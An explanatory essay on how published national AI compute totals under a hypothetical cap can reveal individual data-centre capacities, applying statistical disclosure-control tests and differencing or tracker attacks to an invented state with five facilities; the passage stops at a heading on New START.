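# What published compute totals reveal over repeated declaration rounds

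## Compute declarations and what a total is meant to hide

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement of how much AI computing capacity it has on its territory. This capacity consists of specialised chips in data centres, and developers run thousands of them together for months to train the largest AI models. Proposals for international limits on AI often start with chips because they are physical, expensive and countable. Under a cap, for example, each state would accept a maximum capacity and declare how much it has on regular dates, called rounds.

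A state could declare its compute by handing over a list of its data centres with the chips in each, or by publishing only a total, which is the sum of the capacities of all its declared facilities. A facility is one data centre site that counts towards the total. With only the total, anyone can see that a state declaring 1,400 complies with a cap of 1,500, without seeing the list. But the total depends on the capacity of every facility, which helps a rival, meaning anyone who uses published totals to learn what the state wants hidden. A rival may already know some of the capacities, and will see a new total at every round.

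### One unit for many kinds of chip

Data centres contain different chips, so adding them up takes a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A definition precise enough for a treaty comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a full draft agreement written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. They set one H100e at 989 trillion arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers. They also give it in Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure that US export controls use:

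TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do per second, in trillions, and the 2 counts the two operations in each step. For the H100 this gives 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Including the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just by working with shorter numbers. A chip that does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP at both lengths. A facility's capacity in H100e is the number of chips of each type times that type's TPP, summed over all types and divided by 15,824. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, relaying TechCrunch, puts the threshold of a planned US export rule at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, which is close to the 758 that this division gives.

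The H100e unit measures the maximum speed of chips, regardless of how they are being used. It leaves out memory, an omission Scher and colleagues accept because they judge raw speed more important. It also doesn't distinguish between chip types. A facility of 80,000 H100e could hold 80,000 H100s, 32,000 newer chips worth 2.5 H100e each, or a mixture that includes a domestic design nobody abroad has tested. This helps a state that wants to keep its chip types secret, and it requires no change to the unit.

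### What states would declare, and what is in force

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how much detail a total can leave out. It covers every chip cluster above 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would submit a register of these clusters to a new international technical body within 120 days of entry into force. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

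The draft requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but the same article also requires it to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The two states with the most to hide from each other would therefore see each other's full registers.

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations, requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and limiting clusters outside monitored facilities. They don't propose capping a state's total compute or publishing it. The closest provision to a cap would let the agreement's governing council limit yearly chip production. A scheme in which each state publishes its total and keeps its register at home would be much less intrusive than this draft, but also less informative.

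Other proposals come closer to publishing aggregates, though they cover how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between uses such as research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, develop a version in which a company logs every workload in a private database and publishes only the share of compute that goes to each use. In their illustration, research on new capabilities takes 66% of compute in a company that is not slowing down and 20% in one that is. They think robust auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. As with a state's total, the company keeps the detailed record private and publishes only a few sums.

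For states, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to locate chips. Inspectors could visit data centres and count the chips, starting from what the state reports. Or the chips could attest to their own location, which would need better chip security but might reveal only roughly where each chip is.

None of this was in force by late November 2026. No agreement capped any state's compute, and the talks between the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, were about other things. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the dialogue as a confidence-building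 measure, not arms control, because it has no mechanism for verification or enforcement. The two governments had also discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The presidents then met in Shenzhen and reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on 20 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement contains it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Around the same time, President Trump declared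 his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Scher and colleagues had written a year earlier that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist, and that still looks right.

### What a state would rather keep to itself

Chip types are a good place to start because the rivalry over them is open. On 20 November Bessent also said that China was buying few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can get under licence, and that its own chips were probably many years behind. A register of types and quantities would replace this outside guess with a count, and Washington could use it to see where its export controls work and where they fail.

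Locations matter because someone might attack them. Scher and colleagues say openly that they want chips gathered into declared facilities partly because such facilities are easier to watch and, "if necessary", to disable. For a state that fears an attack, the register of these facilities is both proof of its good faith and a list of targets.

A total is also meant to hide commercial plans. In many countries companies own most of the large data centres, and a company's capacity gives its competitors a fair idea of how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve. The timing of an expansion is also sensitive. A competitor that sees new capacity at one site can expect a new product, and a foreign government may interpret the same growth as preparation for something more threatening.

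Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think the danger from disclosure is moderate. They distinguish declarations of ownership (what large clusters an organisation has) from declarations of usage (what it runs on them). Usage declarations would contain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and the algorithms behind it, so anyone who obtained them would gain an economic benefit directly. They argue that ownership declarations are less useful to a competitor or an adversary. They acknowledge that an adversary could use these to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite that risk. Deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the risk.

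The ranking seems right, but the Cold War comparison is not enough to support public declarations. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 START treaty's agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams was classified, so the two governments shared this information only with each other. A published figure also reaches commercial competitors and every other country. Baker and colleagues themselves say that technology for protecting usage declarations could also cover ownership declarations, if states wanted that.

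### Reassurance that also helps an opponent

The general problem is older than AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to limit their arms when both sides would save money by it. They argue that a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side look, but is deterred by what else the other side would see. They therefore find the standard answer, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete.

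They put this into a model with two states, one that may arm and one that watches. Suppose that the arming state cheats for one period. With probability λ the effort succeeds at once, and then everybody knows. If it doesn't succeed, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The chance that cheating comes to light in that period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). When the arming state allows no monitoring on its territory, a deal is possible only if

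δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − V) − k

S is what the deal saves both sides compared with no deal, so it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, where W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it has the new arms, V is what it gets if caught and punished, and k is the cost of arming. The factor δ, a little below 1, discounts the future.

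More openness raises τ. With λ at 0.1 (the numbers here are invented), raising τ from 0.2 to 0.6 lifts the bracket from 0.28 to 0.64, so the same reward can outweigh a temptation more than twice as large. This is the argument for declarations. But in the model, openness can also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict and worsen those of the state it watches. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Where it is severe, any deal open enough to reassure one side is too dangerous for the other.

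A published compute total is a voluntary report. Coe and Vaynman consider voluntary reports alongside the more familiar inspectors and surveillance flights, and warn that such reports "may enable unintended inferences about undisclosed information".

Their historical cases suggest that the trade-off has hindered arms control. On their reading, Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to overthrow the regime, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered the building of large warships, which each side could verify by espionage alone. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

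Scher and colleagues think that data centres above 100,000 H100e, like those warships, are hard to hide, because their size and power use are visible from outside. Under a compute cap, a rival who can see a lot from outside needs less from the declaration, but can also combine more evidence, such as satellite images and estimates of chip sales, with whatever the state does publish.

The model fits a compute cap only roughly. In the model, a state either arms or doesn't, although Coe and Vaynman expect similar results when a state can choose how much to arm. The watching state can also miss a violation, but it never accuses an innocent state. If a state deliberately blurs its totals, the watching state could make either mistake.

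### An invented state

In this example, a state has five facilities, A to E, and has agreed to a cap of 1,500 thousand H100e. All figures are in thousand H100e. Headroom is the cap minus the true total.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rounds 4 to 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facility A | 900 | 900 | 930 | 930 |
| Facility B | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Facility C | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
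| Facility D | 80 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Facility E | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **1,400** | **1,460** | **1,480** | **1,480** |
| Headroom | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

In round 2, D adds 60. In round 3, A adds 30 while E loses 10, so the total rises by 20. Nothing changes after that. If the rounds were 90 days apart, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the first and eighth would be 630 days apart. At 2025 H100 prices, the round 1 capacity would cost about $44 billion, so this is a major AI power.

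The state publishes the row of totals, which are true and exact, and keeps the five rows above it secret. Whether it also has a sixth, undeclared facility is a separate problem for inspectors and intelligence services. Anyone who knows the cap can subtract the total to find the state's headroom, which is only 20 by round 3. A state that doesn't want to reveal its headroom would have to let someone check the exact total in private instead of publishing it.

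### Who is looking, and what counts as a leak

How much a total reveals depends on what its reader already knows. A foreign state is an outsider that has the published totals and its own intelligence. It is also the rival that cares most about locations and military uses.

An operator inside the declaring state already knows one of the secret terms. The company that runs A knows its own 900, so when the state publishes 1,400, the company can subtract and learn that the other four facilities have exactly 500 between them. In a small market, that may be most of what it wanted to know about its competitors. A foreign government with a source inside the company can do the same subtraction.

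When several states publish one joint total, each member can use its own figure to learn about the others. Suppose the example state and an ally with 600 announce a combined 2,000. Outsiders don't know the split, but the ally can subtract its own 600 to get the example state's 1,400. With a third member in the group, each would learn only the sum of the other two, unless two of them shared their figures.

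In discussions of AI verification a leak usually means that someone gets at data without permission, which is how Baker and colleagues define it. By that definition a total that a state publishes on purpose can never leak anything, however much a rival deduces from it. A more useful definition for totals looks at the rival's knowledge. Before publication, the rival can place a secret quantity somewhere between a lower and an upper limit. If the total lets the rival draw those limits closer together, it leaks, and the size of the leak is the amount by which the range has shrunk:

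leak = (upper − lower) before − (upper − lower) after

Suppose that before round 1 the company that runs A knew only that the combined capacity of the other four facilities was between 300 and 800, a range of 500. Afterwards it knows the exact figure, so the range is zero and the leak is 500, the largest possible. Yet the same publication can leak nothing to the company about facility B alone. If the company had placed B between 100 and 400 and knew nothing about C, D and E, learning that all four add up to 500 rules out no value in that range.

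A leak always concerns a particular quantity and a particular rival, so calling a total safe makes little sense without naming both. Once random noise is added to the published figure, there are often no hard limits on the true value, and the range has to be one that contains it with a stated probability, such as 95%.

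## Checking a single round for totals dominated by one facility

Statistical offices faced this problem long before anyone proposed compute caps. They collect confidential figures from companies, such as turnover or production, and publish the totals. When only a few companies contribute to a total, a reader may be able to work out what one of them reported, so the offices test each total before releasing it. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by statisticians at European national offices, gives a formula for each of the usual tests and describes the attack that test is meant to stop.

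When the tests are applied to a compute total, each facility counts as a contributor. X is the total, x₁ is the largest contribution and x₂ is the second largest. In thousands of H100e, round 1 of the example has X = 1,400, x₁ = 900 (facility A) and x₂ = 250 (facility B). Facilities C, D and E also happen to total 250.

### Counting the contributors

Under the minimum frequency rule, a total is unsafe if it has fewer than n contributors. Offices normally set n at 3, because totals with one or two contributors reveal exact figures. If A were the state's only facility, the published total of 900 would be A's capacity. If the state had only A and B, it would publish 1,150, and each operator could subtract its own capacity to get the other's. An outsider would learn only that the larger facility's capacity is between 575 and 1,150.

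The example state's joint total with its ally fails for the same reason. Adding a third member would bring the count up to three but might not help much. If the new member has only 100, the joint total is 2,100, and the ally can subtract its own 600 to conclude that the example state has at most 1,500, which is 7% above the true figure. Counting contributors therefore prevents exact disclosure but still allows close estimates.

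### Measuring how much the largest contributors hold

A total with many contributors can still be close to the figure for just one of them. Hundepool and colleagues describe a region with one big mining company and fifty very small ones, where the big one has 99% of the turnover. Anyone who knows which company is the big one can use the region's total to estimate its turnover to within about 1%, without any inside figures. This attack works because of dominance, which means that one or two contributors make up most of a total.

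The (n,k) dominance rule is the test for this. A total is unsafe when the n largest contributions exceed k percent of it:

x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices* describes the rules of 14 US agencies as of about 2004. Among them, the Economic Research Service of the US Department of Agriculture used n = 1 and k = 60 and required at least three reports. In round 1, A has 900, or 64% of the total. A (1,60) rule allows 840, so the total fails.

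The choice of k sets a minimum error for the outsider. If the largest facility has no more than 60% of the total, an outsider who uses the total to estimate that facility's compute overshoots by at least 100/60 − 1, or 67%. In round 1 the outsider would overshoot by only 56%.

A rule that tests only the largest contributor's share can still pass a total that lets another contributor closely estimate the largest contribution. *Methodological Background of Cell Suppression in τ-ARGUS* (Giessing, 2004), a guide to software that statistical offices use to protect their tables, gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The largest is only half the total, so the total is safe under a (1,60) rule. But the second-largest contributor can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that the largest contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% above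 the true figure. For this reason, Hundepool and colleagues call the combination of a minimum count and a (1,k) rule inadequate. The Economic Research Service used that combination.

### The second-largest contributor as attacker

The p% rule is built against this subtraction. A total is unsafe when the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest to within p percent:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

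The left-hand side is the sum of all contributions except the two largest. It is also the second-largest contributor's error if it subtracts its own figure from the total and attributes the rest to the largest. With one or two contributors, the left-hand side is zero, so the total fails at any p and the office doesn't need to count contributors separately.

It is enough to test this one pair. If some contributor j estimates some other contributor i in the same way, the error is X − xᵢ − xⱼ, and its size relative to the target is that divided by xᵢ. The error is smallest when i and j are the two largest, and dividing by the largest target makes the ratio smaller still. Round 1 shows the pattern:

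| Who is looking | Target | Highest possible value | True value | Too high by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider | A | 1,400 | 900 | 56% |
| C's operator | A | 1,280 | 900 | 42% |
| B's operator | A | 1,150 | 900 | 28% |
| A's operator | B | 500 | 250 | 100% |

B's operator can estimate A most closely, with an upper limit of 1,150. The total therefore passes the p% rule at p = 10 and fails it at p = 30, with the boundary at 27.8. The rule covers only the upper limit. If B's operator also knows that there are five facilities and that its own is the second largest, it can work out that C, D and E have at most 750 together, so A has at least 400.

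The result depends on which company runs each facility. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which also uses the p% rule, first combines each company's records within a total. If one company ran both B and C, it would know 370 of the 1,400 and could work out that A is at most 1,030, which is only 14% above A's true value. A compute total tested facility by facility can therefore look safer than it is if a few companies run most of the sites.

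### Why the tests disagree about round 1

The same total passes some tests and fails others:

| Test | Round 1 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 contributors | 5 | Passes |
| (1,60) dominance | A has 900; limit 840 | Fails |
| (2,80) dominance | A and B have 1,150; limit 1,120 | Fails |
| p% with p = 10 | C, D and E have 250; at least 90 needed | Passes |
| p% with p = 25 | C, D and E have 250; at least 225 needed | Passes |
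| p% with p = 30 | C, D and E have 250; at least 270 needed | Fails |

It looks odd that the total fails the (1,60) rule, which is built against an outsider, and passes the p% rule at 10, which is built against a better-informed insider. The reason is that the two demand very different errors. Giessing shows that a (1,k) rule is the same as a p% rule against a rival who contributes nothing, with

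k = 100 × 100/(100 + p)

So k = 60 corresponds to p = 67. The (1,60) rule protects A by a wide margin against a weak attack, while p = 10 protects it by a narrow margin against a stronger one. The oddity disappears when the margins are equal. At p = 10, the dominance limit for one contributor is 91%, and A's 64% is well below it. At p = 67, the total fails both tests.

The results for (2,80) and p = 25 differ for another reason. These settings are equivalent by the same formula, and both rules guard against estimates by the second-largest contributor. But the (2,k) rule measures the error in that contributor's estimate as a share of the total, while the p% rule measures it as a share of the target. The error of 250 is 18% of 1,400, below the 20% that the (2,80) rule requires, and 28% of 900, above the 25% that the p% rule requires. Hundepool and colleagues prefer the p% rule because a (2,k)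 rule tends to block safe totals. This seems right for compute, since a state cares about how closely somebody can estimate facility A, which doesn't depend on the size of the total.

The state still has to decide which rival it is protecting against and how close an estimate can come before it does harm. An insider is the safer assumption, because a foreign government may have a source in one of the companies. One way to express how close is too close is a protected range, the band of values around a facility's true capacity within which a rival should be unable to place it. If the state wants nobody to place A within 90 of its true 900, p is 10 and the round 1 total is acceptable. If it wants a band of 270 on each side, p is 30 and the total is not acceptable. The right band depends on what a rival could do with the estimate, so statistical arguments can't settle it.

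The state should also keep its value of p secret. Hundepool and colleagues call this "absolutely essential", and the US Census Bureau applied the p% rule without publishing the value. Suppose B's operator knows that the state publishes a total only if it passes at p = 25. When the total appears, the operator can infer that C, D and E together have at least a quarter of A's capacity. A is therefore at most 1,150/1.25, or 920, which lowers the operator's upper limit from 28% above A's true capacity to 2% above it. If the known p were 10, the limit would be 1,045, still 16% too high. Publishing the test and its threshold in a treaty would therefore weaken the protection the test provides.

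This inference works only if the state is free to withhold a total that fails the check, as statistical offices are. A state that must declare in every round has to publish the total anyway, and under a cap, withholding it would also look like a violation.

### Two commodities with too few producers

Withholding is common in US statistics on strategic minerals. Uranium is the closest parallel to compute, because a handful of large sites account for national output. EIA, the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, reports production of 4,891 thousand pounds of uranium concentrate in 2014 and 174 thousand in 2019. For 2020 its table has only a W, which stands for "Data withheld to avoid disclosure of individual company data". For 2021 it reports 21 thousand pounds. The gap in the quarterly series runs from the second quarter of 2020 to the second quarter of 2021 (Shear and Brown,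 2025, *U.S. uranium production in 2024 was highest in six years*).

EIA's *Domestic Uranium Production Report First-Quarter 2026* (2026) withholds the national production total for 2020, even though six plants were producing at the end of that year. A rule requiring at least three plants would have allowed EIA to publish it. Either too few companies owned the plants or one company dominated production, but EIA's table shows only a W, without the reason. An estimate of the total is still available. World Nuclear News' *US uranium production up again* cites a World Nuclear Association figure of 6 tonnes of uranium for 2020, which is about 16 thousand pounds of concentrate.

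EIA eventually stopped protecting these figures. It explained in its *Agency Information Collection Extension* (2021) that imports had displaced most domestic producers and that it now had to withhold all state and regional data, so the survey was losing its practical use. Most of the companies it asked didn't mind if informed readers worked out their figures from the totals, mainly because the information was already public. EIA therefore decided to treat production as public and now publishes output plant by plant.

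In EIA's figures for the first quarter of 2026, the White Mesa mill in Utah produced 788,404 of 1,039,075 pounds, or 76%, so the national total would fail a (1,60) rule. The second-largest producer, Alta Mesa in Texas, made 97,022 pounds. Had EIA published only the total, Alta Mesa's operator could have subtracted its own output and concluded that White Mesa produced at most 942,053 pounds, 19% more than it actually did. The total would therefore have passed at p = 10 and failed at p = 20, much like the example state's.

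A state could adopt part of EIA's approach. If everybody already knows A's capacity, the state loses little by publishing the 900, and the other four facilities are better protected than A was. The closest estimate would come from C's operator, who could subtract 900 and its own 120 from the total and work out that B has at most 380. That is 52% above B's actual capacity, so the total would pass at p = 30. But a state that wants to keep A's capacity secret can't do this.

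US lithium production is an example of a total with a single contributor. The US Geological Survey (USGS) withheld the 2020 output of Albemarle, then the country's only producer of lithium carbonate. A year later USGS surveyed two producers and still withheld the data, since each could have subtracted its own output from the total to find the other's. *Lithium*, the agency's annual summary (Jaskula, 2026), gives no US production for 2021 to 2025. It also leaves the United States out of the world total, because otherwise anyone could find US production by subtracting the other countries' output. It omits US consumption too, since production can be calculated from consumption, imports and exports.

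Even so, the summary puts an upper limit on the withheld figure. Jaskula reports that US net imports in 2024 were 1,330 tons (3,020 tons imported minus 1,690 exported) and covered more than 50% of consumption. Domestic production therefore covered less than half and, leaving aside changes in stocks, was below 1,330 tons. The plant is also publicly documented. In 2020, USGS put its capacity at 5,000 tons of lithium carbonate a year, which contains about 940 tons of lithium. For 2025, USGS said that US production had increased but still withheld the amount. Because so much is already known about this one site, publishing the withheld figure would add less than its absence suggests.

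### What a rival already knows about the other facilities

The basic p% rule assumes that an attacker knows its own contribution and nothing about the others. The uranium companies' answer to EIA shows how easily this assumption fails in a small industry. Hundepool and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a total from 100 companies, 99 of which are publicly listed and must publish their figures, so anyone can subtract those figures from the total to find the last company's. A rule based only on the number of contributors would have to require at least 101 to block this total. Hundepool and colleagues doubt that a statistical office should go that far, since it usually can't tell how many figures outsiders have.

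The prior-posterior rule, or (p,q) rule, brings such knowledge into the test. Suppose that the second-largest contributor can already estimate the combined capacity of the smaller ones to within q percent. It subtracts its own figure and this estimate from the total, and what remains is its estimate of the largest. The error can be no greater than the error in its estimate of the smaller ones, which is q percent of X − x₁ − x₂. The total is unsafe when this is less than p percent of x₁, or

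X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/q) × x₁

With q = 100, this is the ordinary p% rule, which assumes the attacker knows only that the smaller contributors' capacity is between zero and twice its real value. With q = 20 and p = 10, the test is as strict as a p% rule with p = 50.

In round 1, which passed comfortably at p = 10, the right-hand side is 9,000/q. This exceeds the combined 250 of C, D and E when q is below 36. B's operator can therefore estimate A to within 10% of its true capacity from only a rough idea of the three smaller facilities. If it can estimate their combined capacity to within 20%, or between 200 and 300, it knows that A has between 850 and 950.

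A foreign state with no facility in the total can do the same, except that it has to estimate B as well. The four smaller facilities have 500 between them, so an 18% error on that sum is 90, or 10% of A. An outsider would struggle to estimate the figures for most businesses in a national survey this accurately. Large data centres are easier because outsiders can estimate their capacity from satellite images, and A, B and C are all above the size that Scher and colleagues consider hard to hide. A rival that knew the exact figures for B and C but nothing about D and E could work out that A is at most 1,030, the same 14% error as a company that ran both sites. If it also knew D's figure, the upper limit would be 950, less than 6% too high.

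The state has to choose q without seeing its rivals' estimates, and it should choose a low value for facilities this visible. At q = 10 and p = 10, the total passes only if C, D and E together are at least as large as A. They have 250 and A has 900, so the round 1 total fails.

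## Subtracting one round's total from the next

The disclosure tests apply to one total at a time, but a state under a cap publishes a series of them. At p = 10, and against a rival with no outside knowledge, the example state's totals pass in every round. In round 2, for example, facilities C, D and E have 310 thousand H100e between them, and the test requires only 90 thousand. But a rival who knows that only D changed between rounds 1 and 2 can subtract the first total from the second (1,460 − 1,400 = 60) and learn that D's new hall holds exactly 60 thousand H100e. Statisticians use the term differencing for subtracting one published total from another to isolate what differs between them.

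D has less than 10% of the round 2 total, so that total alone reveals very little about D. Subtracting one total from the next cancels everything that stayed the same, including A's 900, and leaves only D's increase of 60. Differencing is therefore most dangerous for facilities that a single total hides well. The rival still doesn't know that D had 80 before, but a state that wants to hide its expansions will care more about the 60.

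Subtracting round 2's total from round 3's gives 20, because A added 30 and E lost 10. An outsider who knows that A grew and E shrank can conclude only that A grew by at least 20. An outsider who missed the change at E would put A's growth at exactly 20, which is a third too low. E's operator knows that E lost 10, so it can work out that A added exactly 30.

From round 4 on, every difference is zero. A rival that has watched a new hall go up at C can infer even from a zero that the hall doesn't yet hold any declared chips, unless another facility lost the same amount of compute.

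### The difference has to pass the tests too

Write Δᵢ for the change in facility i's capacity between two rounds. Then

X(round 2) − X(round 1) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

Facilities that didn't change contribute nothing. The difference is a total in its own right, with the changed facilities as its contributors, so it is safe only if it passes the tests as well. It usually has very few contributors:

| Rounds compared | Difference | Changes behind it | At least 3 contributors? |
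| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 60 | D +60 | No |
| 2 and 3 | 20 | A +30, E −10 | No |
| 1 and 3 | 80 | D +60, A +30, E −10 | Yes |

The last row doesn't help the state, because anyone can use the round 2 total to split the 80 into 60 and 20.

The p% rule needs care when applied to changes between rounds, because it relies on the insider's upper limit. Changes can be negative, so an unseen loss may have offset part of a larger gain, which leaves the insider with no upper limit. The insider can still make an estimate, and its error is the sum of the changes the insider doesn't know about. If those changes cancel out, the estimate is exactly right, but the insider can't tell.

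*Statistical disclosure control for HESA*, a review for the UK's Higher Education Statistics Agency, calls differencing "the biggest problem in SDC [statistical disclosure control], and it has no solution". Part of the reason is computational. An office with N earlier outputs can compare a new one with each of them, but comparing it with every pair takes on the order of N² checks, and with every triple N³. This hardly matters for a compute declaration, because eight rounds make only 28 pairs and a laptop could check every combination of rounds.

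The review's other reason, that future outputs matter as well as past ones, applies in full, because the state can't check round 2 against a round 3 that hasn't happened. The usual remedy is to require so many contributors that two totals seldom differ by only one or two of them, but a state with five facilities doesn't have enough.

The problem is worst if declarations begin while a state is still building. Suppose the example state had opened its facilities one per round, in the order A to E, each at its round 1 size. The totals would have been 900, 1,150, 1,270, 1,350 and 1,400. The last total passes at p = 10 on its own, but the first total and the differences between successive totals give the capacity of every facility. If the rival also knows the order in which the facilities opened, it has nearly the whole register.

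### Other pairs of totals that differ by one facility

Subtraction can also reveal a facility's compute when the totals come from the same round. Suppose that in round 1 the state publishes its national total of 1,400 and a total of 500 for its southern region, which contains B, C, D and E. Both totals pass at p = 10, but their difference of 900 is facility A's compute. Joint totals for alliances carry the same risk when the membership differs. If the example state and its ally publish a joint total of 2,000, and also publish a total of 2,100 with a third member, the third member's total is 100.

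A breakdown by chip type can expose a facility if one type is concentrated there. If the state declares that imported chips account for 1,340 of its 1,400 total, domestic chips account for the remaining 60. A rival who knows that only C uses domestic chips can then work out that C has exactly 60 in domestic chips, which is half of its capacity.

The difference between two totals is especially easy to interpret when one is a revision of the other. Suppose the state finds that it undercounted site E in round 1 and corrects the total from 1,400 to 1,405. Both totals describe the same date, so the difference can't include construction at other sites. If the state explains which site it corrected, as an inspector might well demand, it also discloses the size of the error there.

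Changes of definition work in a similar way. If the parties raise the reporting threshold so that E no longer counts, the round 1 total falls by E's whole 50. States would be tempted to publish both versions for one date, so that readers can compare the old series with the new, but the two versions together disclose E exactly. A new conversion factor can reveal how many chips of one type a state has:

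number of chips = change in the total / change in the chip's H100e value

Suppose the parties lower the value of one domestic chip model from 0.8 to 0.7 H100e, and this reduces a state's total by 6,000 H100e. Dividing 6,000 by 0.1 shows that the state has 60,000 of those chips, a count that otherwise could not be read from a total in H100e.

When a facility enters or leaves the total, the change reveals its whole capacity. If E closed after round 8, the total would fall from 1,480 to 1,440, and a rival who knew about the closure would learn that E had held a capacity of 40 in every round since its last change.

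### Trackers

These cases are all examples of an attack that computer scientists worked out for databases in the 1970s. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) describes the attack on a database that never shows individual records but answers questions about groups, such as the sum of the salaries of all women. To protect individuals, the database refuses any question about fewer than k of its n records, or about more than n − k.

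Their example has 12 university employees and k = 2. Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science, so the database won't give the salary total for that group. But it will give the total for all five women, $90,000, and for the four women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. Dodd therefore earns $15,000. The second group is the tracker. In general,

q(C) = q(A) − q(T)

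where q is the sum for a group, C is the person the attacker wants, A is a larger group containing C, and T is A without C.

This method needs a new tracker for each person. Denning and colleagues add a general tracker that works for everyone in the database. It uses any group T of medium size, such as the men, and asks for the sum over "C or T" and the sum over "C or not T". When C matches only Dodd, the database returns $119,000 for the men plus Dodd and $90,000 for the women, who already include her. Together, the two sums count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total of all salaries, $194,000, leaves her salary of $15,000.

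A general tracker must contain between 2k and n − 2k records, so it can exist only when n is at least 4k. A variant with two groups works down to n = 3k. With five facilities and k = 2, neither is possible, but simple subtraction still works. If the state published totals only for groups of two or three facilities, a rival could subtract the total for B and C (370) from the total for A, B and C (1,270) to get A's total of 900. Denning and colleagues conclude that trackers nearly always exist and are easy to find, and that a limit strict enough to stop them would make the database useless. A state cannot provide exact totals for arbitrary groups and also keep every facility's total secret.

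In their model, the attacker chooses the questions, and the records don't change during the attack. A rival reading a series of declarations can't choose which group of facilities to query. It has to wait until some facilities change, and those become the group. This makes the attack slower, but the state can't withhold its totals, because the agreement requires it to publish them every round.

Each published total is an equation whose unknowns are the facilities' capacities. Eight rounds with five facilities give 8 equations and 40 unknowns, but data centres rarely change, so a rival who knows which facilities changed and when has only eight unknowns, the five starting capacities and the three changes. The totals determine one of them, D's 60, and limit the others. A rival would learn which site changed mostly from satellite images, which belong with the other outside evidence.

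### Quarterly and yearly rounds

When a state declares less often, each difference combines more changes. If the example state declared once a year instead of every 90 days, it would publish the totals for rounds 1 and 5, 1,400 and 1,480, and their difference of 80 would combine all three changes.

| Who is estimating | Target | Quarterly rounds | Yearly rounds | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
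| An outsider who has noticed only D's new hall | D's growth | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| A's operator | D's growth | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| D's operator | A's growth | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| E's operator | A's growth | 30 | 90 | 30 |

Here each operator subtracts its own change from the difference and attributes the rest to the target. With yearly rounds, the best estimate of D's growth is 17% too low, so the difference would pass at p = 10 and fail at p = 20. E's operator, which previously estimated A's growth exactly, now overestimates it threefold. D's operator gains nothing from quarterly rounds, because it doesn't know about E's loss in either case.

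The effect depends on how often facilities change. Suppose changes come at random, at an average of λ per round. Among the rounds with any change at all, the share with exactly one is

λ / (e^λ − 1)

At three changes a year, roughly the example state's pace in its first year, λ is 0.25 for monthly rounds, 0.75 for quarterly rounds and 3 for yearly ones. About 88% of nonzero monthly differences would then isolate a single facility, compared with 67% of quarterly differences and 16% of yearly ones.

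Infrequent rounds don't always hide individual changes, however. When the only change in a year is one new hall, the yearly difference reveals that hall's compute as exactly as a quarterly one would. Even when several changes are blended together, a rival that later learns that A added 30 and E lost 10 can work out from the difference of 80 that D added 60. A yearly schedule also gives a state that exceeds the cap up to a year before it must declare again, so the other parties have good reason to want frequent rounds.

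### What analysts read into the New START totals

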